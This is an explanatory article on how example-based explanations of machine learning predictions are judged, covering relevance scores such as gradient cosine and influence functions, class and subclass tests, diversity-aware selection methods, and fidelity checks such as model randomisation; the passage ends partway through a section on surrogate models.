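# Judging Example-Based Explanations by Relevance, Fidelity and Prediction of the Model's Errors

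## What an example-based explanation is and what can be asked of it

An example-based explanation explains a machine learning model's output by showing a few stored cases, usually from the model's training data. For example, a classifier, a program that sorts photographs into a fixed set of classes, might label a new photograph "cat" and show three training photographs of cats beside the label. The implied reason for the label is that the new photograph resembles these three. Other explanation methods highlight influential pixels or list the weights of input features. An example-based explanation consists entirely of cases, which a person with no training in machine learning can look at and compare.

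The idea comes from case-based reasoning, a branch of AI in which a program solves a new problem by retrieving a similar old one and adapting its solution. According to *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks* (Keane and Kenny, 2019), the first systems that paired a neural network with a case retriever for explanation date from 1999. In the paper's example, a network predicts the price of a house. The retriever finds houses with similar features, weighting each feature by its importance to the network, and shows their prices.

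A formula determines which three cats appear, and different formulas select different cats. A user cannot tell from the display why these three appear and not three others.

### The relevance score

*Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) gives the definition that most of this literature can share. Each training example is a pair z = (x, y) of an input and its label. The query is the input that needs explaining, and q denotes the query together with the label the model gave it. A relevance score R(q, z) assigns a number to every training example, and the explanation is the example with the highest score, or the k examples with the highest scores, where k is three in the cat case.

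q contains the model's predicted label because the true label is unknown at prediction time. The method therefore explains a prediction of "cat" in the same way whether or not the animal is a cat.

The score also ranks every document in the pool, but the user sees only a few of them. In *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) select between 1 and 25 documents from a pool of about 86,600. The usual rule is to take the highest-ranked documents, but there are other rules because the top few may be near-duplicates.

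Most relevance scores for classifiers are of two kinds. Some compare inputs or the model's internal representations of them, and others compare the changes that two examples would make to the model during training.

| Score | Formula for R(q, z) | What a high value means |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | −‖φ(q) − φ(z)‖² | The two descriptions lie close together |
| Dot product | ⟨φ(q), φ(z)⟩ | They point the same way, or one is very long |
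| Cosine | ⟨φ(q), φ(z)⟩ / (‖φ(q)‖ ‖φ(z)‖) | They point the same way, whatever their length |
| Gradient dot product | ⟨g(q), g(z)⟩ | A training step on z would lower the loss on q |
| Gradient cosine | ⟨g(q), g(z)⟩ / (‖g(q)‖ ‖g(z)‖) | The two examples call for changes in the same direction |
| Influence function | ⟨g(q), H⁻¹g(z)⟩ | Training without z would raise the loss on q |

**Similarity scores.** In the first three rows, φ turns an example into a list of numbers. The simplest choice is the raw input, such as the brightness of each pixel, and the alternative is a hidden representation. A neural network processes an input in layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the previous one. A hidden representation is the list at any layer between input and output. The network computes its answer from the last hidden representation. Two photographs of cats in different poses may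 share few pixel values and still have similar representations at that layer.

The choice between distance, dot product and cosine can change which example is selected. Suppose a query has the vector (1, 1) and two stored examples have the vectors (1, 1) and (5, 0). The first example ranks higher by distance and cosine because its vector is identical to the query's. The second ranks higher by dot product, with 5 against 2, because its vector is longer.

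The choice of φ matters more. A score computed on raw pixels does not depend on the model, so it would return the same photographs if an untrained network replaced the trained one. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) describes two ways to make the score depend on the model. One measures distance between hidden representations, and the other weights each input feature by its importance to the model. Neither guarantees a distance that makes sense to a person. *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier, 2020) points out that features differ in importance and interact, so a good measure may have to be complicated, and a user who cannot see why two cases count as similar is unlikely to accept one as a reason for the other.

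For text, the representations can also come from a separate language model, or a search formula such as BM25, which ranks documents by weighted word overlap, can replace them. Neither option uses the model being explained.

**Gradient scores.** Understanding the last three rows of the table requires some background on training. The loss measures how badly the model does on one example. For classifiers it is commonly −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the example's label. This loss is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and about 2.3 when p is 0.1. The gradient g(z) lists, for each model parameter, how fast the loss on the example z rises as that parameter increases. Training moves the parameters a small step against the gradient.

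A training step of size η on example z changes the parameters by −η g(z), which changes the loss on the query q by roughly −η ⟨g(q), g(z)⟩, where ⟨g(q), g(z)⟩ is the gradient dot product. If the dot product is positive, a little more training on z would make the model more confident in the label it gave the query. The gradient cosine divides the dot product by the lengths of the two gradients, so an example gains no advantage from having an unusually large gradient.

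Unlike the similarity scores in the table, these scores depend on labels. Suppose the training set of a cat-or-dog classifier contains the same photograph twice, once labelled "cat" and once, by mistake, "dog". The two copies have identical representations, so they are equally similar to any query. But their gradients point in opposite directions, so for a query that the model calls "cat", one copy scores positive and the other negative.

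Gradient scores still depend partly on input similarity. Hanawa and colleagues show that, for a linear classifier, the gradient cosine equals cos(r, r′) · cos(x, x′), where x is the input and r is the model's residual, the gap between its predicted probabilities and the label. The first factor measures how closely the model's errors on the two examples align in direction, and the second measures how similar the inputs are.

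Researchers disagree somewhat about which gradient to use. In *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021) use the gradient of the model's output rather than the loss. They measure how much the output on one input would change if training slightly changed the output on another. If it would change just as much, the network cannot distinguish the two inputs. They object to loss gradients because these also reflect the training objective, and because with noisy labels the gradient of the loss remaining at the end of training points in random directions.

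The influence function asks about removal: how much would the loss on the query rise if the developers had trained without z? The direct answer requires retraining the model once for every stored example. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought an approximation from statistics into machine learning. With n training examples, the rise in loss is about (1/n) ⟨g(q), H⁻¹g(z)⟩, and since 1/n is the same for every example the ranking can ignore it. (Their own formula measures the effect of giving z more weight, and so carries a minus sign.)

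H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. It measures curvature, or how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. Removing z shifts the parameters little in directions where the loss curves steeply, because even a small move would raise the loss on the other training examples. The inverse H⁻¹ gives more weight to directions where the loss is nearly flat, since the parameters can shift further there.

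Koh and Liang show the Hessian's effect using a simple classifier that separates handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the Hessian, every training 7 appears to help the model recognise a test 7, and every training 1 appears to hurt. When the Hessian is included, many of the training 7s turn out to be harmful, because they look so unlike the test image to this model that training on them makes "7" a less likely answer. The derivation assumes a smooth loss with a single minimum that training has reached. Neural networks generally do not meet these assumptions, and the estimates can fail for them.

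Gradient scores estimate an effect of training, while using similarity scores means assuming that closeness is what matters. Some developers make this distinction explicit. For example, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a 2026 paper, retrieves training text by closeness in the model's own representation under the heading "Similarity not causation", and makes no claim about what retraining would do.

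*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 scoring methods on seven fine-tuned language models and five tasks. The methods' rankings of the training data agreed moderately when the methods drew on the same source of information, but agreement across sources was low and varied with the task. A user who switches to a method that draws on a different source should therefore expect different examples.

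### Supporting, contrasting and representative examples

The three cats support the prediction. Stored cases can also serve other purposes, and a display is easy to misread if the purpose of its cases isn't labelled.

Supporting examples come from the top of a relevance ranking. When the ranking uses influence scores, the bottom is informative too. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) explains that removing a positively scored example from the training set should lower the model's confidence in its prediction, while removing a negatively scored one should raise it. Strongly negative examples are therefore training data that counted against the prediction "cat".

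Contrastive examples show where the prediction would change. The counterfactual is the nearest stored example that the model labels differently from the query, perhaps a fox in the same pose as the queried cat. The semi-factual is the farthest stored example that still gets the same label, perhaps an animal that looks little like the queried cat. Together they give some idea of the decision boundary, the border between inputs that the model labels differently. Poché and colleagues note that a boundary can be convoluted enough to cross the line between the two examples several times, and that a sparse dataset may hold no counterfactual close to the query.

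Prototypes represent a class or a whole dataset, such as a few typical cats or the centre of each cluster of cat photographs. In their simplest form, they do not depend on the query, so every photograph labelled "cat" would come with the same prototypes. Some models classify an input by comparing it with learned prototypes, so the prototypes help produce the answer.

The criteria below apply most directly to supporting examples. A fox would be a poor supporting example for "cat" but may be an excellent contrastive one.

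### Three questions about the same display

An explanation is relevant if its examples bear on the case being explained. A user should be able to recognise what connects the three photographs to the query. Hanawa and colleagues treat relevance as part of plausibility, the requirement that an explanation convince its users. One minimal condition they set is that the top example belong to the class the model predicted.

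Fidelity, which many papers call faithfulness, is whether the examples reflect what the model did. Convincing examples can lack it, since anyone could assemble three cat photographs without consulting the model. Keane and Kenny report an older form of this distinction, between explaining how a system reached its answer and explaining why the answer is good.

Fidelity takes almost no extra work for a nearest-neighbour classifier (k-NN), which finds the k stored examples closest to the query and predicts from their labels. Chen and Shah (2018) observe in *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* that the neighbours it displays are the data that drive the prediction. When neighbours accompany the output of some other model, Hüllermeier calls them a surrogate. They stand in for a different computation, and someone has to check how well they represent it.

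Examples can also be judged by whether they help a user tell when the model is wrong. This is called error prediction, and for a doctor or a loan officer it may be the main reason to want an explanation. *Comparables XAI* (2026) starts from a user who looks up similar cases to decide whether to trust a prediction. One of its formulas averages the known values of those cases, weighting each by its similarity to the query. If three equally similar houses sold for 300,000, 310,000 and 320,000, the average is 310,000, and a prediction of 450,000 is worth checking. For classifiers, Hüllermeier suggests looking at the neighbours' labels, since trust in the prediction should be higher the more they agree. Charpiat and colleagues propose counting how many training examples the network treats as similar to the query.

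All of these signals require that the examples' labels can differ from the model's prediction. If a system only retrieves photographs labelled with the predicted class, the user sees three cats whether the model is right or has mistaken a fox for a cat. The labels then give no sign of the error, and the user might notice it only by looking carefully at the pictures.

An explanation can do well on one of the three questions and badly on the other two. Koh and Liang trained the top layer of an image network to separate dogs from fish, using 900 training images of each, and computed influence scores for a photograph of a fish that the network classified correctly. Some of the most helpful training images were dogs. A system could show the user one of those dogs to explain the label "fish".

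There is good reason to think the dog image is a faithful explanation. Training only the top layer amounts to fitting a simple logistic regression, and in a separate test on handwritten digits, influence scores for that kind of model closely matched the effect of removing examples and retraining. The image fails on relevance because a user sees a dog offered as evidence for a fish. It also misleads users about whether the model is wrong, since someone who sensibly treats an example from the wrong class as a warning sign would reject a correct answer.

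## Relevance of the examples to the case

People can disagree about whether a frog helps explain why a cat counts as an animal. To measure relevance without asking people, researchers have therefore looked for conditions that nearly everyone would accept and counted how often each relevance score meets them.

### The class and subclass tests

Hanawa and colleagues proposed two such conditions. The identical class test is the one mentioned earlier: the top-ranked training example must carry the label that the model gave the query. (The comparison uses the predicted label, so after a wrong prediction an explanation passes by showing an example from the wrong class.)

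The identical subclass test is stricter. It requires the top example to be of the same kind as the query, even when the class label covers several kinds. If the class "animal" contains cats and frogs, the top example for a cat should be another cat. To run this test, Hanawa and colleagues took datasets with known classes, split the classes at random into two groups, and trained a model only to tell the groups apart. The original classes served as hidden subclasses. On CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, one group might hold cats, trucks and ships. They grouped the classes at random because a natural grouping, such as animals against vehicles, could favour some scores over others. They also tested only queries that the model classified correctly, because the group predicted for a misclassified query does not contain the query's subclass.

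The experiments used two image datasets, two datasets of short texts and two of tables. Hanawa and colleagues trained a logistic regression and at least one neural network on each. In each of ten runs, they trained the model on a subset of the data, drew 500 queries, scored all the training examples against each query, and recorded the share of queries that passed. They then averaged the shares across runs.

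| Relevance score | Class test | Subclass test |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine, raw input | 0.669 | 0.621 |
| Cosine, last hidden layer | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Cosine, all hidden layers | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Dot product, last hidden layer | 0.579 | 0.284 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.996 | 0.753 |
| Influence function | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Relative influence (explained below) | 0.779 | 0.659 |

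The gradient cosine almost always passes the class test, while the influence function usually fails it. With small convolutional networks on the two ten-class image datasets, the influence function passed for 9% and 10% of queries, about the same rate as drawing a training image at random.

For example, one headline reported a poll in which John Kerry was widening a lead in California, and the model correctly labelled it "World". Gradient cosine ranked another election poll first, with George Bush two points ahead of Kerry. The top example by last-layer cosine was a story about a hurricane nearing the Bahamas, labelled "Sci/Tech", and by influence function it was one about the death of a Greek judo athlete, labelled "Sports". Cosine on the raw words, which does not use the model, also ranked the Bush and Kerry poll first.

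The 0.996 is less impressive than it looks, because the gradient cosine uses the labels. For a linear classifier, one of the gradient cosine's two factors is the cosine between the model's residuals on the two examples. A residual is negative only in the entry for the example's own label, so the residual cosine can be negative only when the two labels differ. A score that only checked whether the labels agree would pass the class test every time, even though it could show the user any example with the same label.

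The subclass test guards against this, since the labels contain no information about the hidden kinds. Hanawa and colleagues found that the residual cosine alone performed at about chance level there. The full gradient cosine averaged 0.753, the highest figure in the table, but that average includes logistic regression, which has no hidden layers and so is missing from the hidden-layer rows. Over the seven neural networks that those rows do include, the gradient cosine averages 0.72 and the cosine on all hidden layers averages 0.74. The gradient cosine therefore does not lead on neural networks, where most users would want it to. Hanawa and colleagues still recommend the gradient cosine, because the all-layers cosine failed a separate check of whether a score depends on the model.

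Success also varied greatly between datasets. The gradient cosine found the right subclass for 97% of queries with a network trained on handwritten digits, but for only 43% with a similar network on CIFAR10. The models may explain part of this gap. When Hanawa and colleagues plotted the hidden representations, digits and questions formed fairly clear clusters by subclass, whereas CIFAR10 photographs and news headlines formed vague ones. A network trained to put cats and trucks in the same group may hardly learn to separate them, and if so, its gradients will not separate them well either.

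Users usually see several examples, so Hanawa and colleagues also ran a version of the tests in which all of the top ten examples have to pass. On the same CIFAR10 network, the gradient cosine still passed the class test for 92% of queries, compared with 33% for last-layer cosine. It passed the ten-example subclass test for 1% of queries, so a user who looked at all ten photographs would nearly always find at least one from the wrong subclass.

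Language models that write free text have no classes to compare. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) extends the class test to them by using the task or source dataset of each training text as its label. For a collection of safe and unsafe conversations, the label is the safety rating, because harmful training text is expected to make harmful output more likely. On that collection, GTE-Small, a general-purpose text embedding model, found matching examples more often than AirRep, the attribution method that the paper introduces. AirRep did better than LoGra, a gradient-based method. GTE-Small doesn't use the model whose output needs explaining, so a method can do well on this kind of test without any information about that model.

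### Why a few examples win for every query

The rates for dot products are low because a large gradient can produce a large dot product even when it points mostly in a different direction from the query's. Suppose the query's gradient is (1, 0), training example A has the gradient (0.9, 0.1), and training example B has the gradient (5, 8). A gradient step on A would change the model in nearly the same way as a step on the query, while a step on B would make a much larger change, mostly in another direction. B still ranks higher, because its dot product with the query is 5 and A's is 0.9.

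| | A: (0.9, 0.1) | B: (5, 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product with (1, 0) | 0.9 | 5 |
| Cosine with (1, 0) | 0.99 | 0.53 |

B ranks first by dot product, but A ranks first by cosine. By dot product, B would rank above A even for a query whose gradient was identical to A's, with a score of 5.3 to 0.82. A bad example ranks above a good one whenever the length of the bad one's gradient, multiplied by its cosine with the query, exceeds the length of the good one's gradient, so a bad example with a long enough gradient can rank first even if its cosine is only slightly above zero.

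Long gradients mostly come from examples that the model gets wrong. For a linear classifier, the gradient is the residual multiplied by the input. In a two-class model, an example whose label gets a probability of 0.99 has a residual of 0.01. A mislabelled example whose label gets a probability of 0.1 has a residual of 0.9, so if the two inputs are equally long, its gradient is 90 times as long. The examples ranked first most often by dot product are therefore likely to be mislabelled or unusual.

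Hanawa and colleagues checked this on CIFAR10. Few training images had very long gradients, but only those images ranked first under the influence function and the gradient dot product. The same few images came up for queries of many different classes. The influence function has this problem despite its Hessian term because it is also a dot product, computed after the Hessian rescales the gradients.

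Dividing by the lengths turns the influence function into a cosine and fixes much of the problem. The class-test rate rose from 0.09 to 0.82 with the digit network and from 0.24 to 1.00 with a network for news headlines. With the small CIFAR10 network, however, it rose only from 0.10 to 0.12, so length cannot be the only problem there.

### Relative influence

Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, reached a similar solution from a different starting point. They observed that the most influential training examples are often mislabelled or atypical and affect predictions everywhere. They wanted examples that matter specifically for the query, so they limited how much the model as a whole may change. Their method selects the training example that could change the loss on the query the most for a fixed size of change in the parameters.

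The answer takes three steps. Changing the weight of example z by a small amount ε shifts the parameters by −ε H⁻¹g(z) and changes the loss on the query by −ε ⟨g(q), H⁻¹g(z)⟩. If the parameter shift may be no longer than δ, then ε can be no larger than δ / ‖H⁻¹g(z)‖. Putting the largest allowed ε into the expression for the loss gives a maximum change of δ |⟨g(q), H⁻¹g(z)⟩| / ‖H⁻¹g(z)‖. Since δ is the same for every example, the ranking can ignore it, which leaves

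relative influence = ⟨g(q), H⁻¹g(z)⟩ / ‖H⁻¹g(z)‖.

This is the influence function divided by the size of the example's effect on the parameters. For a given query, it ranks the examples in the same order as the cosine between g(q) and H⁻¹g(z). Barshan and colleagues also derived the version in the table above, which limits the expected squared change in the model's losses. It divides the influence function by the square root of the example's influence on itself.

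To see how often the same examples recur, they took 10,000 queries each from the digits and from CIFAR10 and collected the top-ranked training example for each query. On CIFAR10, the influence function selected only 2,279 different examples, while relative influence selected 8,264. Relative influence also selected more typical examples. The digit model gave their labels an average probability of 0.93, compared with 0.17 for the examples selected by the influence function, so it had misclassified many of the latter.

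Barshan and colleagues tested whether the normalisation had removed the effect on the query along with the effect on everything else. For each of 100 digit queries, they removed the top example, retrained the model and measured the change in loss. Removing the influence function's choice raised the loss on the query by 0.0106, compared with 0.0084 for relative influence's choice and 0.0048 for the nearest neighbour. The standard errors are around 0.0025, so these differences are not well established. The side effects differ much more clearly, with a total change in loss across the training set of 0.879 for the influence function and 0.080 for relative influence.

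Their most readable example is a network that guesses the language of a surname. It correctly classified Vasyukov as Russian. The top training names by influence function, including Tokovoi, Nasikan and Bakai, were all Russian names that the network mistook for Japanese. The top names by relative influence were Gasyukov, Tsayukov and Tzarakov, followed by more names ending in "kov".

Most people would prefer the second list as an explanation of this prediction, but someone trying to find out why the network is bad at Russian names might learn more from the first. Barshan and colleagues accept this and note that a data scientist whose data contains spurious samples may well want to see both.

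### What typical examples leave out

An outlier can also be the right explanation when the query is unusual. *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024) tries to measure what is lost when a method suppresses outliers. It defines a class outlier as a training example with high loss that partly resembles another class, such as a picture with features of both a dog and a fish.

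They define relevance as the average similarity between the query and the examples shown for it. In their image experiment, they measured similarity as the cosine between embeddings from a pretrained network. They also measure distinguishability, the extent to which different queries receive different examples. One measure of it is the active domain, the share of the training set that ever appears in an explanation. Another is the overlap between the explanations of two random queries, which is the number of examples they share divided by the number that appear in either.

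Nematov and colleagues' remaining measure, correctness, requires planted labelling rules. They added such rules to a collection of text messages, for instance that every message in French is spam, and confirmed that the model had learned them. Some messages followed a rule and a minority broke it. For the French rule, correctness is the share of examples shown for a French query that are also in French, whatever their label. The following figures are for five examples per query.

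| Method | Relevance | Active domain | Overlap | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.52 | 0.059 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| Datamodels | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.75 |
| Relative influence | 0.76 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.30 |

Relative influence gave the most relevant and most varied examples but was by far the worst at finding examples that reveal the rule. Nematov and colleagues explain that messages covered by the rule, especially those that break it, tend to have high loss because their labels conflict. Relative influence ranks these messages lower, even though they are the ones that account for the prediction.

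The contrast between relevance and correctness is informative, but the relevance figures come from photographs of dogs and fish and the correctness figures from text messages, so the table does not show the same explanations doing well on one measure and badly on the other. The active domain falls as the number of examples per query rises. For the influence function, it drops from 0.095 with two examples to 0.040 with ten. Showing more examples cannot reduce the number of different examples in use, so that number was probably divided by something other than the size of the training set. Comparisons between methods at the same number of examples should still hold.

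A more basic limitation of the relevance measure is that a method that returned the nearest neighbours in the pretrained network's embedding space would, by construction, get the highest possible score. The score of 0.76 therefore shows how close relative influence comes to a similarity search, and the measure cannot detect a connection that the embedding misses.

### Choosing a set of examples

So far each example has been judged separately, but a user sees them together, and three good but near-identical examples can be worth little more than one. In the spam classifier that *AIDE* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024) uses as an illustration, the four most influential training messages for a spam query closely resembled one another. A user could learn from them only that the model had seen similar texts labelled "spam".

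AIDE, the method they propose, first sorts training examples by whether their influence on the prediction is positive or negative and by whether they share its label. It keeps only those with unusually strong influence. For a prediction that seems correct, a user sees positively influential examples from both labels. For an ambiguous one, the display pairs examples that support the prediction with examples of the other class that oppose it. Within each group AIDE then picks the k examples that maximise

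Σ (α · influence + β · proximity) + γ · diversity,

where the sum runs over the chosen examples, influence means its absolute size, and proximity is the cosine between the model's representations of the example and the query. Diversity is one minus the average similarity between pairs of chosen examples. The reported weights are α = 0.2, β = 0.8 and γ = 0.5. Because trying every possible set would take too long, AIDE adds one example at a time, always the one that raises the total most.

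Suppose AIDE has chosen two spam messages with a similarity of 0.95 and needs a third. One candidate is a near copy, with a similarity of 0.95 to both, and would give a diversity of 0.05. Another has a similarity of 0.3 to both and would give a diversity of 0.48. With γ at 0.5, the weighted difference is about 0.22. If the two candidates are equally influential, AIDE picks the second as long as its proximity to the query is no more than 0.27 lower.

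AIDE also uses proximity to handle outliers. An outlier far from the query gets a lower score, but one that resembles an equally unusual query does not, which answers the complaint about relative influence. A weakness of the diversity term is that it can never exceed one, while the sum over examples grows with the size of the set. Each additional example therefore has less effect on diversity, and redundancy has less influence on which examples are chosen.

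Bhatt, Chien and colleagues take a similar approach in *DIVINE* (2021), which adds a diversity term to the total importance of the chosen examples. They recommend setting the term's weight to maximize the average distance between those examples. They also asked 20 participants with computer science experience to compare sets of clothing images. All 20 judged the top five from DIVINE more diverse than the top five by influence function, and 80% did so for the top ten. This confirms that people can see the variety that the formula rewards, but a ranking of sets by diversity can't show whether that variety helped the participants understand a prediction.

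Preferring examples that differ from each other can bring the outliers back, since the example least like all the others is often a strange one. Schoenegger and Roth therefore reward coverage. Their method finds the most similar example in the chosen set for every candidate and adds up these similarities. An outlier adds little to the total because it resembles few other candidates. The first example from the middle of a large cluster adds a lot, but a second one from the same cluster adds almost nothing. A parameter λ sets the balance between influence and coverage, from influence alone at 0 to coverage alone at 1. The method chooses from the 100 top-ranked documents.

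### Rebuilding the query's gradient

Comparing these strategies requires a measure that applies to a whole set. Schoenegger and Roth's selection relevance score measures how well the gradients of the chosen examples can rebuild the gradient of the query. It gives each chosen example a weight, adds up the weighted gradients, and compares the result with the query's gradient:

score = ‖g(q)‖² / ‖g(q) − Σ tᵢ g(zᵢ)‖².

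The weights tᵢ cannot be negative and must sum to one, so that a user can read them as shares of importance. Schoenegger and Roth report the score in decibels, as ten times its base-10 logarithm. If the rebuilt gradient is zero, the error equals the query's gradient, so the ratio is 1 and the score is 0 dB. They treat this as the baseline that a relevant set has to beat.

In the earlier worked example, the query's gradient is (1, 0). Example A, at (0.9, 0.1), leaves a squared error of 0.02, so the ratio is 50, or 17 dB. Example B, at (5, 8), leaves a squared error of 80, so the ratio is 1/80, or −19 dB. In a set containing both, A would get all the weight and the score would stay at 17 dB.

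The experiment used 1,000 queries and three language models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, fine-tuned on a public dataset of instructions. Three methods ranked the documents: DataInf, which approximates influence functions; LESS, which compares gradients; and BM25, which measures word overlap. The scores below are in decibels, for ten examples per query.

| Selection | DataInf | LESS | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
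| Most influential (for BM25, most word overlap) | −22.87 | −22.28 | 22.24 |
| AIDE | −20.70 | −20.39 | 22.08 |
| DIVINE | −17.31 | −19.63 | 23.77 |
| Coverage and rank, λ = 0.5 | −20.26 | −20.21 | 30.00 |
| Random | −2.57 | −2.57 | −2.57 |
| Least influential (for BM25, least word overlap) | −0.14 | −0.14 | −1.01 |

Sets of documents chosen by word overlap reconstructed the gradient well, but sets chosen by either gradient-based ranking did far worse than sets picked at random. Also selecting for coverage improved the gradient-based sets by only two or three decibels, which left them about 18 dB below random choice.

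A score of −22 dB means that the squared error is about 160 times the query's squared gradient. Because the weights sum to one, the rebuilt gradient is an average of the chosen gradients, so an error this large requires at least one of them to be more than eleven times as long as the query's. Long gradients are therefore present here too, but they are not the whole explanation, since Schoenegger and Roth normalised the gradients before ranking the documents. Schoenegger and Roth leave the cause open, but suggest that the instruction data may contain few truly influential examples for a given query.

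The 22 dB for word overlap may also overstate how close the match is for a typical query. It corresponds to an error only 8% as long as the query's gradient, which is remarkably small for two different texts. The per-model figures imply that Schoenegger and Roth averaged the ratios before converting them to decibels. If so, a few queries with near copies in the pool could raise the average a great deal, because their error is almost zero.

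The oddest result is that the least influential documents, those with influence scores nearest zero, beat random choice and every other gradient-based selection. Schoenegger and Roth argue that this makes sense because removing such documents is least likely to push the model away from its original prediction, which in their view makes the documents suitable support for it. They add that the scores are not necessarily high in absolute terms.

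A simpler explanation is that the chosen gradients are very short. Any average of them would then be close to the zero vector, and the score would be close to 0 dB whatever the documents are about. The reported figures fit this. A score of −0.14 dB is a ratio of 0.968, so these sets rebuild the query's gradient slightly worse than the zero vector does. A short vector at right angles to the query's gradient, about 18% as long, would give that result. Schoenegger and Roth's aggregate over set sizes from 1 to 25 is also what a constant ratio of 0.968 would produce. Adding documents does not improve the reconstruction, although it should if their content were relevant.

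The least influential documents therefore seem to rank first because they contribute almost nothing, while random ones score lower because they have longer gradients that point in other directions. This can happen because the weights must sum to one. Without that rule, irrelevant documents could be given weights of zero, and no set would score below 0 dB with the best available weights. Schoenegger and Roth tried other rules in preliminary experiments and saw no substantial change in the order of the strategies, so the order may not depend on this rule. But a score just under 0 dB is no evidence that a set is relevant, even if the set ranks first.

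To validate the score, they trained each model for one more step on the chosen documents and measured how much more likely its original output became, compared with a step on random documents. The rank correlation between this gain and the selection relevance score was 0.09 over all sets and 0.58 for sets above 0 dB. They take the higher correlation as a sign that the score is useful once a set is relevant enough.

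The results by method are less encouraging. Above 0 dB, the correlation was between 0.48 and 0.53 for sets chosen by word overlap. For DataInf and LESS it was negative on all three models, ranging from −0.06 to −0.42, so a higher score among their sets went with slightly less support for the original output. The 0.58 reflects how the score behaves for documents that share many words with the query, and relying on it to compare influence-based sets would be a mistake.

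### Are these minimal requirements?

The main objection to the class and subclass tests is that they measure what looks convincing. Hanawa and colleagues themselves present both as tests of plausibility. They defend the tests as a minimum requirement, so failing rules out a relevance score for this purpose, but passing does not show that its explanations are good. A user shown an example from the wrong class may reject a correct answer and eventually stop using a good model. They cite *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports that people avoid algorithms after seeing them err.

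The defence is reasonable for the class test, though the evidence for it is indirect. The cited work concerns people who watched an algorithm make errors, and Hanawa and colleagues did not test whether a strange example next to a correct answer has the same effect. The requirement also applies only to supporting examples shown to an end user. AIDE shows positively influential examples from the other class to mark where the prediction would change. A developer looking for mislabelled data needs the outliers that the class test penalises.

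The defence of the subclass test is weaker. Hanawa and colleagues consider the objection that some users would accept a frog as a reason for calling a cat an animal, since both have eyes. They reply that users will not all group animals in the same way, so only an example of the same subclass is plausible to everyone. But plausibility to everyone is a demanding standard, and explanations that fall short of it may still satisfy most users. A low subclass rate is better treated as a drawback to weigh than as grounds for excluding a method.

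The tests can also be very easy to pass. On handwritten digits, ranking the training images by raw pixel distance passes both tests for 93% of queries, even though this ranking ignores the model.

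## What fidelity to the model can mean

Fidelity needs its own tests, and the most direct ones involve changing the training data and retraining the model. Because retraining takes a lot of compute, researchers have also proposed tests that need less, but these use quite different definitions of what it means for examples to reflect a model.

### Dependence on the model

An explanation that would be the same for any model cannot reflect what one particular model did. Adebayo and colleagues built a test on this idea in 2018 for methods that highlight parts of the input, and Hanawa and colleagues adapted it to examples. In this model randomisation test, they score every training example against a query twice, first with the trained network and then with a network of the same design with random parameters. They then compute the rank correlation between the two sets of scores. A correlation of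 1 means training did not change the ranking, and a relevance score passes if the correlation is close to zero.

| Score | Raw input | Last hidden layer | All hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | Failed | Passed | Failed |
| Cosine | Failed | Passed | Failed |
| Dot product | Failed | Failed | Failed |

All the gradient scores passed, including the influence function, relative influence and the gradient cosine. Scores on the raw input failed with a correlation of exactly 1, because they never use the network. Scores on hidden layers failed less clearly, with correlations near zero on photographs and news headlines but above 0.7 on handwritten digits and vehicle measurements. Hanawa and colleagues count this as failure because on some datasets the scores can return examples that have little to do with the model.

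A likely reason for the high correlations is that two digits with similar pixels tend to have similar representations even in an untrained network. This is especially true in the early layers, which the all-layers scores include.

Passing the test proves little. Suppose a program seeds a random number generator with the network's parameters and gives each training example a random score. Any change to the parameters would completely reshuffle the ranking, so the program would pass, but its examples would explain nothing. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that highlighting methods can also pass and still be uninformative for later tasks. It also describes a companion test, in which the developer trains the model on shuffled labels and checks that the explanations change. Gradient scores would probably pass this second test easily, because their formula uses the labels directly.

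Failing the randomization test is not conclusive either. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues that highlighting methods can fail for reasons other than ignoring the parameters, such as the choice of task. The digits may be such a case for example-based explanations. If a trained network treats digits as similar when their pixels are similar, a faithful score should rank them much as pixel distance does. A random network that preserves pixel similarity would then produce a similar ranking, so the faithful score would fail.

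There is also evidence that models contain useful information about influence before training. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) computed attribution scores for the language model GPT-2 before and after fine-tuning it on a set of Wikipedia articles. They tested how well the scores predicted the outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the articles. The scores from before fine-tuning did slightly better, with a rank correlation of 0.182 against 0.161. For most of the attribution methods they tried, even scores from networks with random parameters did better than chance.

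These results don't contradict the randomisation test, since two sets of scores can each correlate at under 0.2 with the truth and still be unrelated to each other. But they suggest that, before training starts, the data and the network's design partly determine which examples will matter. A moderate correlation between the two rankings is therefore weaker evidence against a score than a correlation of 1.

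### Agreement with a simpler model

Another approach builds a surrogate, a simpler model that predicts from examples, and measures its agreement score, the fraction of test inputs on which its prediction matches the network's. Iwata and Yoshikawa (2021) use this as their definition of faithfulness in *Training Deep Models to Be Explained with Fewer Examples*. They call an explanation faithful for one input if the surrogate and the network choose the same class. Checking this doesn't require the true label, so a system can do it for every new query.

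The best-known surrogates of this kind are twin systems, which pair a neural network with a k-NN case retriever. *How Case Based Reasoning Explained Neural Networks* (2019) uses the term only for pairs in which the network predicts and the retriever explains, with feature weights mapped from the network to the retriever.

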